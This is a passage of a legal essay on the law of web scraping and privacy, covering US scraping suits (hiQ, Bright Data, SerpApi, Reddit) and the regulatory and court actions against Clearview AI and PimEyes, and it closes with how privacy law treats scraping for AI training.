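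hiQ never got a trial. Its business had collapsed, and it had also paid freelancers to log in to LinkedIn and check employees' identities, some of them through fake accounts. In November 2022 Chen ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and through the fake accounts, although he left part of its defence on the scraping for trial. A month later hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban, and undertook to delete the profile data and the code that had collected it. People who cite *hiQ* for a right to scrape seldom mention how it ended.

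An earlier Ninth Circuit case shows how much the login matters. Power Ventures ran a website that combined a person's social media accounts in one place, and its users gave it permission to enter their Facebook accounts. In 2016 the court held that Power had broken the CFAA by continuing to do so after Facebook told it to stop, despite the users' permission.

### What hiQ's judges made of users' privacy

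LinkedIn told the Ninth Circuit that it was protecting its members. Two outside groups that usually agree took opposite sides, with the Electronic Privacy Information Center backing LinkedIn and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, backing hiQ.

The judges found little evidence that people with public profiles "actually maintain an expectation of privacy" in them. In its privacy policy, LinkedIn warned members not to post anything they wouldn't want to be public. LinkedIn's best evidence was that more than 50 million members had used Do Not Broadcast, a setting that stops the site from alerting a member's contacts when she changes her profile. The judges answered that many of those members may not have wanted to pester their contacts. They also noted that LinkedIn itself, through its Recruiter product, told recruiters about changes to a profile without the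 member's knowledge.

This answers LinkedIn's objection, since LinkedIn sold the same practice, but members may still object. The word "actually" makes privacy depend on what people predict, a test that the Supreme Court had found inadequate in *Smith v. Maryland*. That test would let LinkedIn remove a member's claim by editing its privacy policy. Members can also have a claim against hiQ even though LinkedIn treats them in a similar way.

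The judges also paid too little attention to what hiQ sold. Someone who updates her profile in the hope of a new job wants recruiters to notice, but she doesn't want her manager to know. hiQ sold Keeper to employers to identify workers who might be recruited away. About 50 million members had used Do Not Broadcast, which stops LinkedIn from notifying their connections of profile changes, and this is at least some evidence that members cared about who noticed. Since hiQ had to show that the balance of hardship tipped sharply in its favor, unclear evidence about so many people should arguably have counted against it.

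The judges accepted that some members might keep a privacy interest, but decided that, on the evidence before them, it did not outweigh the likely destruction of hiQ's business. They also listed breach of privacy among the claims that victims of scraping might still bring. The judges' conclusion would seem right if a recruitment agency scraped Ruth's work profile, which she wrote for recruiters, but it is much harder to accept for Keeper.

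### Meta and X against Bright Data

After *hiQ*, the platforms relied on their terms of service instead of hacking law. Their main opponent was Bright Data, an Israeli company that scrapes websites and sells the results. It also sells tools and proxy networks, which route requests through other people's internet addresses, to customers who do their own scraping.

Meta sued Bright Data for breaking the terms of Facebook and Instagram, and the case came to Judge Chen, who had handled *hiQ*. Bright Data had held accounts on both sites, so it had agreed to the terms at some point, but Chen ruled against Meta in January 2024. He read the terms as governing what people do when they use the services as account holders, and Meta had no adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta pointed to Bright Data's tools for defeating CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people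 from machines, but Chen did not accept that getting past a CAPTCHA was the same as getting past a login. Meta dropped the rest of the case soon afterwards.

Chen was interpreting one company's wording, so the ruling is easy to overstate. Meta has since rewritten its terms to forbid automated collection by logged-off visitors too, but it would still have to show that a visitor without an account had agreed to them.

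X's suit against the same company relied on broader terms, which forbade scraping "in any form, for any purpose" and claimed to bind everyone who viewed the site. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (May 2024), Judge William Alsup, of the same federal court in northern California, dismissed all of X's claims. He divided them into claims about access to X's computers and claims about copying and selling the posts.

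The access claims failed for lack of facts. X had not accused Bright Data of using an account to scrape, and it gave no facts to support its statement that scraping burdened its servers. Alsup observed that a scraper may even burden servers less than a reader does, since a browser fetches dozens of files to display a page and a scraper may need only one. X limited how many posts a visitor could see and used CAPTCHAs, but in his view these measures did not make public posts any less public.

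The copying claims failed because of copyright law. X's users own their posts, and X holds only a non-exclusive licence, which lets it use the posts but not stop others from using them. X was trying to use its terms to gain the power to exclude others, which copyright law gives to the owners. Alsup found that X's rules conflicted with federal law in three ways. They would override users who were happy for others to copy their posts, block fair use (the limited copying that copyright law allows without permission), and restrict the copying of facts, which copyright law leaves free for everyone.

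Under this reasoning, if Ruth posted about her epilepsy on X, the right to forbid or allow copying of her words would be hers. But copyright protects how she expressed herself and gives her no control over the fact that she has epilepsy. Alsup suggested that state-law claims based on privacy might survive where X's claims had not.

X filed a more detailed complaint, alleging that scrapers made up only 3 to 5 per cent of its overall traffic but as much as 99 per cent of requests to some parts of the site, and that the extra servers cost it more than $100 million a year. It also said that since July 2023 most of its content had been available only to people who log in, and that nobody could scrape at Bright Data's scale without "legions of fake accounts". In a second order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (November 2024), Alsup let X proceed with its claims of trespass and of unlawful and deceptive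 access, but the claims about copying and selling remained barred. X would still have to prove its allegations, but they shifted the dispute to the issues on which hiQ had lost.

X added that its users were probably unaware of Bright Data's scraping, and that it could not meet its duties under California's privacy law if it had no way to delete what an anonymous scraper had taken. X raised the deletion problem to support its own case, but it is a serious concern for any copy that leaves a website.

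Reddit's suit against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the same copyright problem. Reddit filed it in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's crawlers had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them. The claims include breach of contract, trespass and unjust enrichment, but not copyright infringement. Anthropic disputes the allegations and moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims.

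### When an anti-bot system counts as a lock

Google and Reddit have meanwhile sued under Section 1201. Because that section is part of federal copyright law, their claims cannot fail for interfering with that law. Both cases concern SearchGuard, a system Google introduced in January 2025 to block automated access to its search results. According to PPC Land, SearchGuard sends a small program to any browser it doesn't recognise. An ordinary browser runs the program and returns the required information without the user noticing, while most automated visitors fail and get no results.

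SerpApi, a Texas company, sells Google's results to businesses as structured data. Google alleges that SerpApi disguises its queries as human ones and reuses one browser's solved challenge in other browsers. On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the same northern California court, dismissed Google's case. Many results pages hold no copyrighted material, and she permanently dismissed the part of the case about those pages because Section 1201 doesn't protect a barrier around them. Other pages include a Knowledge Panel, a box of facts and pictures that may contain images Google has licensed. She found that Google had not shown that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the images' owners, but she let Google try again on that part.

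Google refiled on 10 August, dropping its arguments about its Shopping and Maps results. It relied on licensing contracts that it had not produced, as Rijo (2026) reported in *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*. The judge dismissed what remained on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until 30 November to amend once more before the dismissal became final.

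Google lost its DMCA suit against the scraper SerpApi because it could not tie the barrier it alleged SerpApi had circumvented to copyrighted works and their owners. As Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. In July she had accepted that Google had adequately alleged circumvention. Stan (2026), in *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi*, therefore overstates the ruling with a headline saying that a court had "just said others can scrape Google".

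Reddit had more success in a case over the same barrier. Google has a licence to show Reddit posts in its results, and Reddit (2025) alleged that SerpApi and two other scrapers collected the posts from there because Reddit's own site blocked them. It counted almost three billion results pages scraped in two weeks of July 2025. It also accused Perplexity, an AI company whose product answers questions from live web searches, of using SerpApi's service. Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and says that Perplexity's answers contained it within hours.

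On 31 July 2026, eleven days after the first Google ruling, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let most of Reddit's case proceed. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that a barrier cannot control access to something that any human can read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that he disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a house only to its residents. Reddit also had the evidence of authority that Google lacked. Its users license their posts to it, and its agreement with Google restricts how Google may use them and requires protection against unauthorised access. Engelmayer dismissed two state-law claims, for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, as in substance copyright claims.

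The lock comparison is a little strained, because a house lock admits a few residents and SearchGuard admits practically any human. It is more persuasive as a distinction between reading and bulk collection. SearchGuard lets people look something up but obstructs a company that wants three billion pages, much as the effort of visiting courthouses once protected the man in *Reporters Committee*. It also does more than robots.txt, which Stein, a judge in the same New York court, had likened to a sign on a lawn. A crawler can ignore robots.txt, but it has to deceive SearchGuard to get a page.

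Courts disagree about whether anti-bot systems restrict access to public data. The two California judges in the Bright Data cases thought that data behind CAPTCHAs was still public, while Engelmayer, in New York, was prepared to treat CAPTCHAs as a barrier to access. The rulings can coexist because the claims differ. A judge in a case about public posts may ask whether the scraper needed a login, while a judge applying Section 1201 may ask whether a technical measure stood between the scraper and a copyrighted work. If other courts adopt Engelmayer's view, a website could get much of the protection of a login wall without requiring human readers to log in.

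Even then, the protection would cover only copyrighted material. Ruth wrote the several sentences in her forum post herself, so a lock in front of it could count. Her address is a bare fact, and a page with only such facts would fall under the part of the Google ruling that the judge made final.

### Who gets to sell public information

The strongest argument for the scrapers is that platforms could gain too much power over public data. The Ninth Circuit warned in *hiQ* that letting social media companies decide who may collect data that they do not own and already show to the public might create "information monopolies that would disserve the public interest". LinkedIn was developing its own analytics at the time, which gave the judges a concrete example. SerpApi quotes the same passage against Google. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*,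 describes the recent lawsuits as attempts to put a toll booth on the open web that are aimed at AI companies but shut out everyone else too.

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had scraped the site for its reports on hate speech, partly for breaking X's ban on scraping. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, he thought X was trying to punish the group for its criticism. Researchers have reason to worry about such bans, because a platform that could enforce them against everyone could decide who collects the data needed to criticize it.

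The platforms answer that they are protecting their users and their investment. Their sale of the same data weakens the claim about users. X offers developers paid access to its posts, and Alsup noted that X allows the sale of copied data "only if X Corp. is paid for it". Reddit has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. Meta had itself paid Bright Data to collect data from other companies' websites.

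A platform's privacy argument still has some force when it sells the data, because a licence can carry conditions. Reddit argues that a licensed buyer has to respect a user's decision to delete a post, whereas an unidentified scraper will keep its copy. Loeb & Loeb report that Engelmayer gave particular weight to how the defendants got round Reddit's delete function, which he thought helped people speak candidly about subjects such as mental health and addiction. Of all the rulings in this line, his comes closest to describing what Ruth was doing on the patient forum. But he counted the damage as harm to Reddit's reputation, and the users who had deleted their posts were not parties to the case.

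A licence also doesn't mean that anyone asked the users. They granted Reddit the right to pass on their posts when they accepted its user agreement, which few people read. The New York ruling may also encourage more sales of users' posts. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*, a lawyer's note on the case, says that companies with clear licences and restrictions on use may be better placed to sue scrapers. A forum that has never sold its members' posts has no such licences to use in court.

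### The login line and the people on the page

In these cases, scrapers that stayed logged off have usually defeated claims under hacking law and contract, while those that used accounts, particularly fake ones, have fared worse. This is a workable rule for companies because a login gives a scraper clear notice that it needs permission and makes it easier to prove that the scraper agreed to the terms.

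Whether a page requires a login is a crude guide to what people are entitled to expect, partly because the platform decides where to put the login. When X closed most of its content to logged-out visitors in 2023, posts that anyone could have opened the week before were now behind a legal barrier. X added that barrier without asking the people who wrote the posts, and could have removed it the same way.

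Three of Ruth's four items illustrate the gap. Her address is on an open page, so a scraper can take it without an account or bypassing any security, and her old college is unlikely to sue over a file it has forgotten. The photograph at the march belongs to her friend, who could complain about copying, and the site might complain about the load on its servers, but neither claim concerns the exposure of her politics. Only the forum post is behind a login. If a scraper registers under a false name to get it, the forum has a good claim in contract, but it could settle that claim for money or sell the scraper a licence.

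People sometimes sue over the scraping of their own data. In 2023 a group of internet users accused OpenAI of taking their posts and personal information to train its models. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the suit, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in 2024 because the complaint was so long and so full of irrelevant allegations that he could not assess the legal claims. He did not rule on the scraping. A better-drafted complaint would still face the main obstacles to such suits. Most people never learn that a scraper has copied their data, and one person's loss is usually too small to justify the cost of a lawyer. Federal courts also require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, which is difficult when the copy is one record among billions. The best-known exception is the class action against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, where people whose faces were in its database could rely on an Illinois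 law that lets individuals sue over the use of their biometric data.

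## Regulators and courts against facial recognition scrapers

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells a search engine for faces built from photographs it copies from the open web. Its customers, now police forces and other government agencies, upload a picture of someone they want to identify and receive other pictures that seem to show the same person. *The New York Times* exposed the business in January 2020, and Canadian regulators began investigating within weeks.

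LinkedIn and X sued scrapers to protect their businesses. Privacy regulators act for the people whose photos were scraped, so they cared less about a website's terms of service than about what Clearview did with the faces.

### How a photograph becomes a search result

The best description of Clearview's system is in the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a dispute over a British fine. The decision repeats the facts that a lower tribunal found after hearing Clearview's general counsel.

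Clearview's crawlers copy images from public web pages, and software discards those without a face. An algorithm turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its features. Two photographs of one person produce similar vectors, and Clearview stores similar vectors close together so that it can find them quickly. When a customer uploads a picture, the system compares its vector with the stored ones and returns up to 120 images in order of likeness. A green circle marks a very close match and an amber circle marks a weaker one. The customer has to decide whether the pictures show the same person.

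Each result includes a link to the original page. Clearview also stores captions and, for pictures from social media, the profile's name and description. It had told the Canadian regulators that it kept no information about names and that its crawler obeyed robots.txt. The British findings only partly support the second claim, because Clearview's own crawlers obey the file but the company also takes images from contractors whose scrapers copy single websites and ignore it. None of the scrapers gets past a password.

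The database held about 3 billion images in early 2021 and more than 20 billion by October 2022, when it was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. By September 2024, the company claimed on its website to have more than 50 billion, according to Fortune (2024).

Suppose a foreign police officer photographs a crowd that includes Ruth Keane and uploads her face. Clearview might return the picture on her work profile, which leads to her name and employer, and the one her friend took at the march for asylum seekers. The two pages may have nothing in common except her face, and connecting them used to require knowing her or her name. Clearview searches by face, so it can link the pages even if her friend never named her. It also keeps the vector it computed from his photo, even if he later closes his page.

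Clearview told the Canadian regulators that this did no more harm than a Google search for someone's name, but to do that search you need to know the name first. Ruth could also use a nickname to keep her forum post separate from her working life, which she cannot do with her face.

### What the regulators decided

Four Canadian regulators published their findings in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). Their guidelines generally require express consent if the information is sensitive, if the use is outside people's reasonable expectations, or if it creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. Clearview had not asked anyone for consent. The regulators considered facial biometrics particularly sensitive and held that people whose pictures were online had "no reasonable expectations" that Clearview would use those pictures for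 identification.

The regulators added that consent could not have cured the fault, because the purpose was inappropriate. They said Clearview was using the pictures for something unrelated to the reasons people had posted them, often to the detriment of the person shown. It also exposed millions of people to misidentification and data breaches, although the vast majority would never have anything to do with a crime. Clearview replied that these harms were hypothetical and pointed to murders, armed robberies and child abuse cases in which its tool had helped the police. It also asked why the regulators were treating it differently from other search engines. They did not resolve that question, saying only that they were investigating Clearview and had no opinion on anyone else.

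Australia's information commissioner, Angelene Falk, reached a similar conclusion later that year. She found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means. She considered that people who use social media or professional networking sites do not expect a company to turn their faces into biometric templates for unrelated purposes.

Five European regulators then found, under the GDPR or the UK's version of it, that Clearview had no legal basis for using the photographs. They also criticised how it had treated people who asked what it held about them. The Dutch regulator imposed the largest fine. According to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), the regulator held that Clearview's business interests did not qualify as legitimate interests, and it treated the sanctions elsewhere in Europe as evidence that the company was breaking the law deliberately.

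| Country | Date of decision | Main findings | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | February 2021 | No consent, inappropriate purpose | None | Recommendation to stop and delete, then binding orders from three provinces |
| Australia | October 2021 | No consent, unfair collection | None | Stop, and destroy the data within 90 days |
| Italy | February 2022 | No legal basis, use unrelated to the original posting | €20 million | Stop and delete |
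| United Kingdom | May 2022 | No legal basis, unlawful use of biometric data, no notice to people | £7,552,800 | Stop and delete (under appeal) |
| Greece | July 2022 | No legal basis, no notice, failure to answer an access request | €20 million | Stop and delete |
| France | October 2022 | No legal basis, failure to respect access and erasure rights | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order | Stop and delete within two months |
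| Netherlands | May 2024 | No legal basis, unlawful use of biometric data, no notice, failure to answer access requests | €30.5 million | Four orders, with up to €5.1 million in further penalties |

The French and British regulators also relied on people's expectations. France's CNIL reasoned that people with photographs online do not reasonably expect those photographs to supply a facial recognition system that states can use for policing. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) considered this use unfair for much the same reason.

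Clearview used the same words to argue the opposite, telling the Canadian regulators that nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy in images they have "placed or permitted to be placed in the public domain". Six years of headlines have made Clearview's use of photographs more predictable, but the regulators' case is better understood as being about what people are entitled to expect. The Canadian finding on purpose, for example, depends on what the pictures were for and whom the new use harms, and neither changes as Clearview becomes better known.

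### Photographs that someone has "manifestly made public"

The GDPR generally forbids companies to use special categories of data, including data about health and political opinions, and biometric data used to identify someone. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". This exception seems to fit Clearview, which takes only pictures that anyone can see.

The Dutch regulator held that the exception did not apply. Finding a picture online does not establish that the person in it deliberately showed it to a wide audience. Somebody else may have posted it. The person may have a private account on a site that doesn't let users hide their profile picture, or may not know they can hide it.

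These reasons cover many photographs, but not those of people who knowingly put their own picture on an open page. FLIB's *Dutch DPA fines for GDPR violation*, an article by the Dutch lawyer Jop Fellinger, calls this part of the decision somewhat hasty, because the regulator had a better argument in its own guidance on scraping. In that guidance, the regulator accepted that someone who changes a private default setting to public makes the information public. It then drew on EDPB guidelines about police use of facial recognition, which distinguish a picture of a face from the biometric template that software extracts from it. Under that distinction, a person who publishes the picture has not published the template.

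Ruth's friend posted the photograph of the march, so the exception fails under either argument. But Ruth herself chose to put a picture on her work profile for strangers to see, so only the distinction between picture and template protects her there.

Under the GDPR's preamble, photographs are not automatically biometric data, but they become so when somebody processes them by technical means that allow identification. The processing therefore matters even if the template adds nothing that wasn't already in the picture, and even if a passer-by who remembers a face does something similar. This makes the exception practically useless to a company like Clearview, because hardly anybody publishes a template of their own face. The argument is less helpful for text. If Ruth writes that she has epilepsy, a scraper doesn't have to extract anything to learn it.

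Even if the exception applied, it would only lift the special ban. Clearview would still need a legal basis, as for any other personal data.

### A foreign company with foreign customers

Clearview's first defence outside the United States has been that foreign law does not apply to it. The Paypers reported that Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying it had no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or the EU, and that the decision was unenforceable.

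This argument was weak in Canada, where police forces and other organisations had opened 48 accounts and run thousands of searches. It was stronger in Britain, where a few organisations had made 721 searches during a trial that ended in March 2020. When the ICO fined Clearview two years later, the company's customers were in the United States and in countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico.

The GDPR applies to a company with no local office if its use of data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory. The First-tier Tribunal, which heard Clearview's appeal against the fine, therefore had to decide what counts as behaviour. It suggested that a description of someone's behaviour will include a verb. A person's height and hair colour don't count, but a photograph may reveal that she smokes, drives, plays a sport or spends time with particular people. The tribunal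 concluded that Clearview's customers monitored behaviour and that Clearview's work was related to that monitoring. But the customers were foreign governments doing police and security work, which the tribunal thought lay outside the GDPR. In October 2023 it therefore ruled that the ICO had no power to fine Clearview.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. The GDPR excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law", but the judges limited this to matters that EU member states have kept for themselves, such as national security. Clearview, a private company, did not gain governments' exemption by selling them a service. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) notes that the regulator won on three of its four grounds of appeal. The fourth, about the British trial, failed.

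The judges also held that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. Its lawyers had argued that monitoring requires somebody to examine the data, not just collect and sort it. The judges thought that automated collection, sorting and storage could be enough if the purpose was to make later profiling possible, even by another organisation. This reading is broad and might worry a company that indexes the web for ordinary searches. It is easier to accept for Clearview, which arranges its files by face and advertised its service to police as an investigative tool that could do more than put a name to a picture. A training corpus is not arranged by person, so the reasoning would not transfer to it without further argument.

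The Upper Tribunal decided only that the ICO had the power to act against Clearview AI. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which must still consider whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was proportionate. The Biometric Update headline *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* therefore overstates the ruling.

Clearview obtained permission to appeal first, as Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reported in March. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, a notice from the barristers' chambers whose members argued both sides, expected it to interest data protection lawyers widely. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds as the charity Privacy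 International, which supports the regulator, described them:

- whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour;
- whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers;
- whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the UK GDPR.

According to the charity, Clearview loses the whole appeal if it loses on the question of its own monitoring, because it does not claim state immunity for its own activities.

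The court had not published a judgment by early December. If Clearview wins, a foreign company could build a database of British faces for foreign police without answering to the British regulator, as long as it had no customers in the country. If it loses, a tribunal will have to decide whether the scraping was unlawful, more than four years after the fine.

### Free expression in Alberta and Illinois

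In Canada, Clearview also argued that privacy law could not forbid its scraping without violating freedom of expression. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia laws waive consent for "publicly available" information, but regulations define the term narrowly. It covers publications such as magazines, books and newspapers, and Clearview said that a public web page was a publication too. The regulators disagreed, reasoning that social media pages change constantly and that users keep some control over them through privacy settings, which they would lose if every open page were a publication. The federal and Alberta exceptions also apply only to information that the person provided, or can reasonably be assumed to have provided, and an automated scraper inevitably takes many pictures that other people posted.

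In December 2021 Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia turned the recommendations into binding orders, which Clearview challenged. The Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld that province's order in December 2024.

Clearview did better in Alberta, where Justice Colin Feasby of the Court of King's Bench held in May 2025 that the province's privacy law applied to the company but was partly unconstitutional. The law exempted "publicly available" information from its consent requirement, but defined the term so narrowly that even a conventional search engine would need consent to copy ordinary web pages. Feasby thought this restricted expression more than the province could justify. He struck out the words that tied publications to magazines, books and newspapers, so that the exception could cover what people post online without privacy settings. The order against Clearview survived because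 he accepted the regulator's separate finding that the company had no reasonable purpose for collecting the pictures.

So the judge considered how Clearview differs from a search engine, a question the regulators had put aside in 2021. Both copy pictures, so he found the difference in what Clearview does with them. This seems right, but it helps Ruth less than it may appear to, because under the amended exception a company with an acceptable purpose could collect her work profile without asking her. It would still need her consent for the photograph from the march, because she did not post it.

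Clearview had made a similar argument in Illinois, claiming that analysing public photographs was speech. In August 2021 a state judge, Pamela Meyerson, accepted that the First Amendment gave this analysis some protection. But she let the case continue, because the Illinois law served an important interest in protecting biometric data and did not stop Clearview from collecting photographs or expressing opinions about them. The two rulings are compatible because Alberta had regulated the copying of web pages, which many people do for good reasons, while Illinois had regulated the extraction of a face's measurements.

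### The Illinois law and the American settlements

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires a private company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Few other American privacy laws give individuals a comparable right to sue.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the act in 2020 and settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent, nationwide ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the act. It also agreed to let Illinois residents opt out and not to serve the state's police for five years. The settlement did not require Clearview to delete the whole database.

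Clearview tried to exclude Illinois residents by blocking searches of photographs whose location data placed them in the state. It also stopped making vectors from images on pages with words such as "Chicago" or "Illinois" in their web addresses, or on servers with Illinois internet addresses. According to the British findings, Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2 per cent of its images carried location data, because most websites remove it when a user uploads a picture. The filters would therefore probably miss many Illinois residents, such as a Chicago woman whose holiday photograph appears on a national site.

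Other people sued for money, and a federal court in Chicago handled eleven of their class actions together. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers negotiated an unusual settlement. The class would receive the value of 23 per cent of the company if Clearview sold itself or listed on a stock exchange. That stake was worth about $52 million in January 2024, when the company's estimated value was $225 million. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else in the United States one.

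On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, cancelled the approval of this settlement. Writing for the court in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Hamilton (2026) explained that the people who would receive one share had nobody bargaining solely for them. Everyone who approved the deal on behalf of the class came from one of the four favoured states. All eight original representatives had refused it, and the lead lawyers had replaced them.

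The judges did not object in principle to the equity stake, or to a settlement that let the scraping continue. They thought the claims outside Illinois were weak. The nationwide claim was for unjust enrichment, meaning that Clearview had allegedly profited unfairly at other people's expense, and Hamilton called it "speculative". The plaintiffs alleged only that Clearview had scraped and analysed photographs already on public view, not that it had obtained the data by hacking or deception. Hamilton described the claims under California, New York and Virginia law as untested, because none of those laws specifically targeted biometric data.

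The court made the remark about hacking while deciding whether the plaintiffs had settled for too little, so the remark does not amount to approval of the scraping. But it does show how much American law outside Illinois still depends on whether a scraper broke in. The European and Canadian regulators found violations without a break-in, and Illinois law requires consent for face scans wherever the picture came from.

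Objectors to the settlement also complained that it would turn victims into shareholders who would gain if Clearview invaded more people's privacy. Hamilton called the objections thoughtful, but replied that their force depended on untested privacy claims. He added that Clearview's database had helped solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people, and that legislators should weigh such benefits against the risks.

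### PimEyes and searches by anyone

Clearview can at least say that its customers are public authorities. PimEyes, which began in Poland in 2017, lets anyone upload a face and see where else it appears online, and charges a subscription for the page addresses. The company says people should use it to look for pictures of themselves, but it has no reliable way of checking whose face a user has uploaded. It also says it does not search social media, which would probably exclude the picture on Ruth's friend's page but not a newspaper's photograph of the same march.

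In October 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected camera glasses to the face search engine PimEyes, a language model and people-search websites. They showed that they could look at strangers and quickly learn their names, and sometimes their home addresses.

The best argument for PimEyes is a German case. Journalists used the service to search for Daniela Klette, a fugitive linked to the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction, and found recent pictures of a woman in Berlin. Police arrested Klette there in February 2024, after more than thirty years on the run. The governing parties then proposed letting the federal police use similar searches. According to the Library of Congress, legal scholars objected that this would breach the German constitution and EU law. The search for Klette succeeded, but it required making every other face in the index searchable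 too.

The data protection commissioner of the German state of Baden-Württemberg began investigating PimEyes in 2021 and opened proceedings for a fine in December 2022. By then the company had moved its registration from Poland to the Seychelles, and its new owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, was based in Georgia. Regulators had already faced the difficulty of pursuing a company abroad when they acted against Clearview.

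### What Clearview has paid and deleted

The European fines and penalties against Clearview total about €105 million, including the disputed British one. No regulator appears to have collected any of it. DutchNews (2024) reported that France's €20 million was still outstanding and that the Dutch regulator did not expect to be paid either. Clearview has no known assets in Europe to seize, and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines.

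Regulators and campaigners have therefore considered action against the people who run Clearview AI. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* reported that the Dutch authority might penalise the company's directors personally. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A personal penalty makes a director consider the risk of travelling to Europe, which an unpaid corporate fine does not.

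Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers, who are within their reach. Sweden fined its police authority 2.5 million kronor in February 2021 for using the service. Clearview withdrew from Canada in July 2020, during the investigation there. According to an order by British Columbia's privacy regulator, the OIPC, Clearview told Canadian regulators that it had stopped serving clients in the country. The Dutch regulator has warned that any Dutch organisation using Clearview is breaking the law. These measures have largely stopped Clearview from selling in several countries, but its crawlers can still copy photos of the people who live there.

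There is even less evidence of deletion. In Australia, a tribunal largely upheld the commissioner's findings in 2023 and Clearview abandoned its challenge. A year later the new privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said she would take no further action, without confirmation that the company had destroyed Australians' data. In 2021 the Hamburg data protection authority ordered Clearview to erase the vector of one man, Matthias Marx, who had complained. Clearview once let UK residents ask it to stop using their pictures, but the British findings describe this in the past tense. It has offered an opt-out in some American states with biometric privacy laws, but this helps only people who know about the company and write to it.

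Deleting one country's faces is also technically difficult. Clearview does not record where the people in its pictures live, and it offered the Canadian regulators only its "best efforts" to limit the images it could identify as Canadian. Its Illinois filter relied on location data and web addresses, which identify few of the relevant pictures. An order to delete everyone in Britain could therefore mean deleting a large part of the database, including pictures of many people who have never been there. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview told the Court of Appeal that such an order could end its business. That may well be true, but the objection is weaker because Clearview chose to collect billions of faces without finding out whose they were.

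## When privacy law lets AI developers scrape personal data

Clearview lost in Europe and Canada largely because it turned the photographs it copied into a search engine for faces. A company training a chatbot may copy some of the same pages, such as Ruth Keane's work profile, but it wants examples of how people write and has little interest in who she is.

Both companies need a legal basis under the GDPR. The more serious findings against Clearview are harder to apply to language models, because they concerned biometric data and a use that could harm the people in the pictures. A language model trained on Ruth's profile doesn't measure her face, and nobody can use it to find her unless it has memorised something about her.

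Image generators are closer to Clearview. Training one doesn't usually involve computing templates that identify people, but the finished generator may be able to fake pictures of a particular person. In its draft guidelines on scraping for generative AI, the EDPB considers a company that collects public voice recordings to sell a voice generator and does nothing to prevent misuse, and concludes that it cannot rely on legitimate interests. A different answer would be hard to justify for a company that did the same with faces.

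### Public information in American and European law

About twenty US states have general privacy laws, and most of them exempt "publicly available" information. If a fact about someone falls under the exemption, these laws give her no right to see it, have it deleted or stop its sale.

California's Consumer Privacy Act has one of the more detailed definitions of publicly available information. It covers information that comes lawfully from government records, and information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the general public. It also covers information from someone the person disclosed it to, if she did not restrict it to a specific audience. It excludes biometric information that a business collects without her knowledge. A Californian can therefore ask a face search company to delete the template of her face even if the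 photograph was public.

If Ruth lived in California, her work profile would clearly be publicly available. Her résumé probably would be too, because she gave it to the college and the college put it on an open page, though she could argue that she meant it only for employers. The forum post is the hardest case. She wrote it for other patients, but anyone with an email address can join the forum, and the definition doesn't settle whether its members are a specific audience.

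A 2024 amendment made clear that the act covers personal information in AI systems that can output it. It left the exemption in place, so if a chatbot repeated Ruth's address from an open page, she would probably have no more claim over the answer than over the page.

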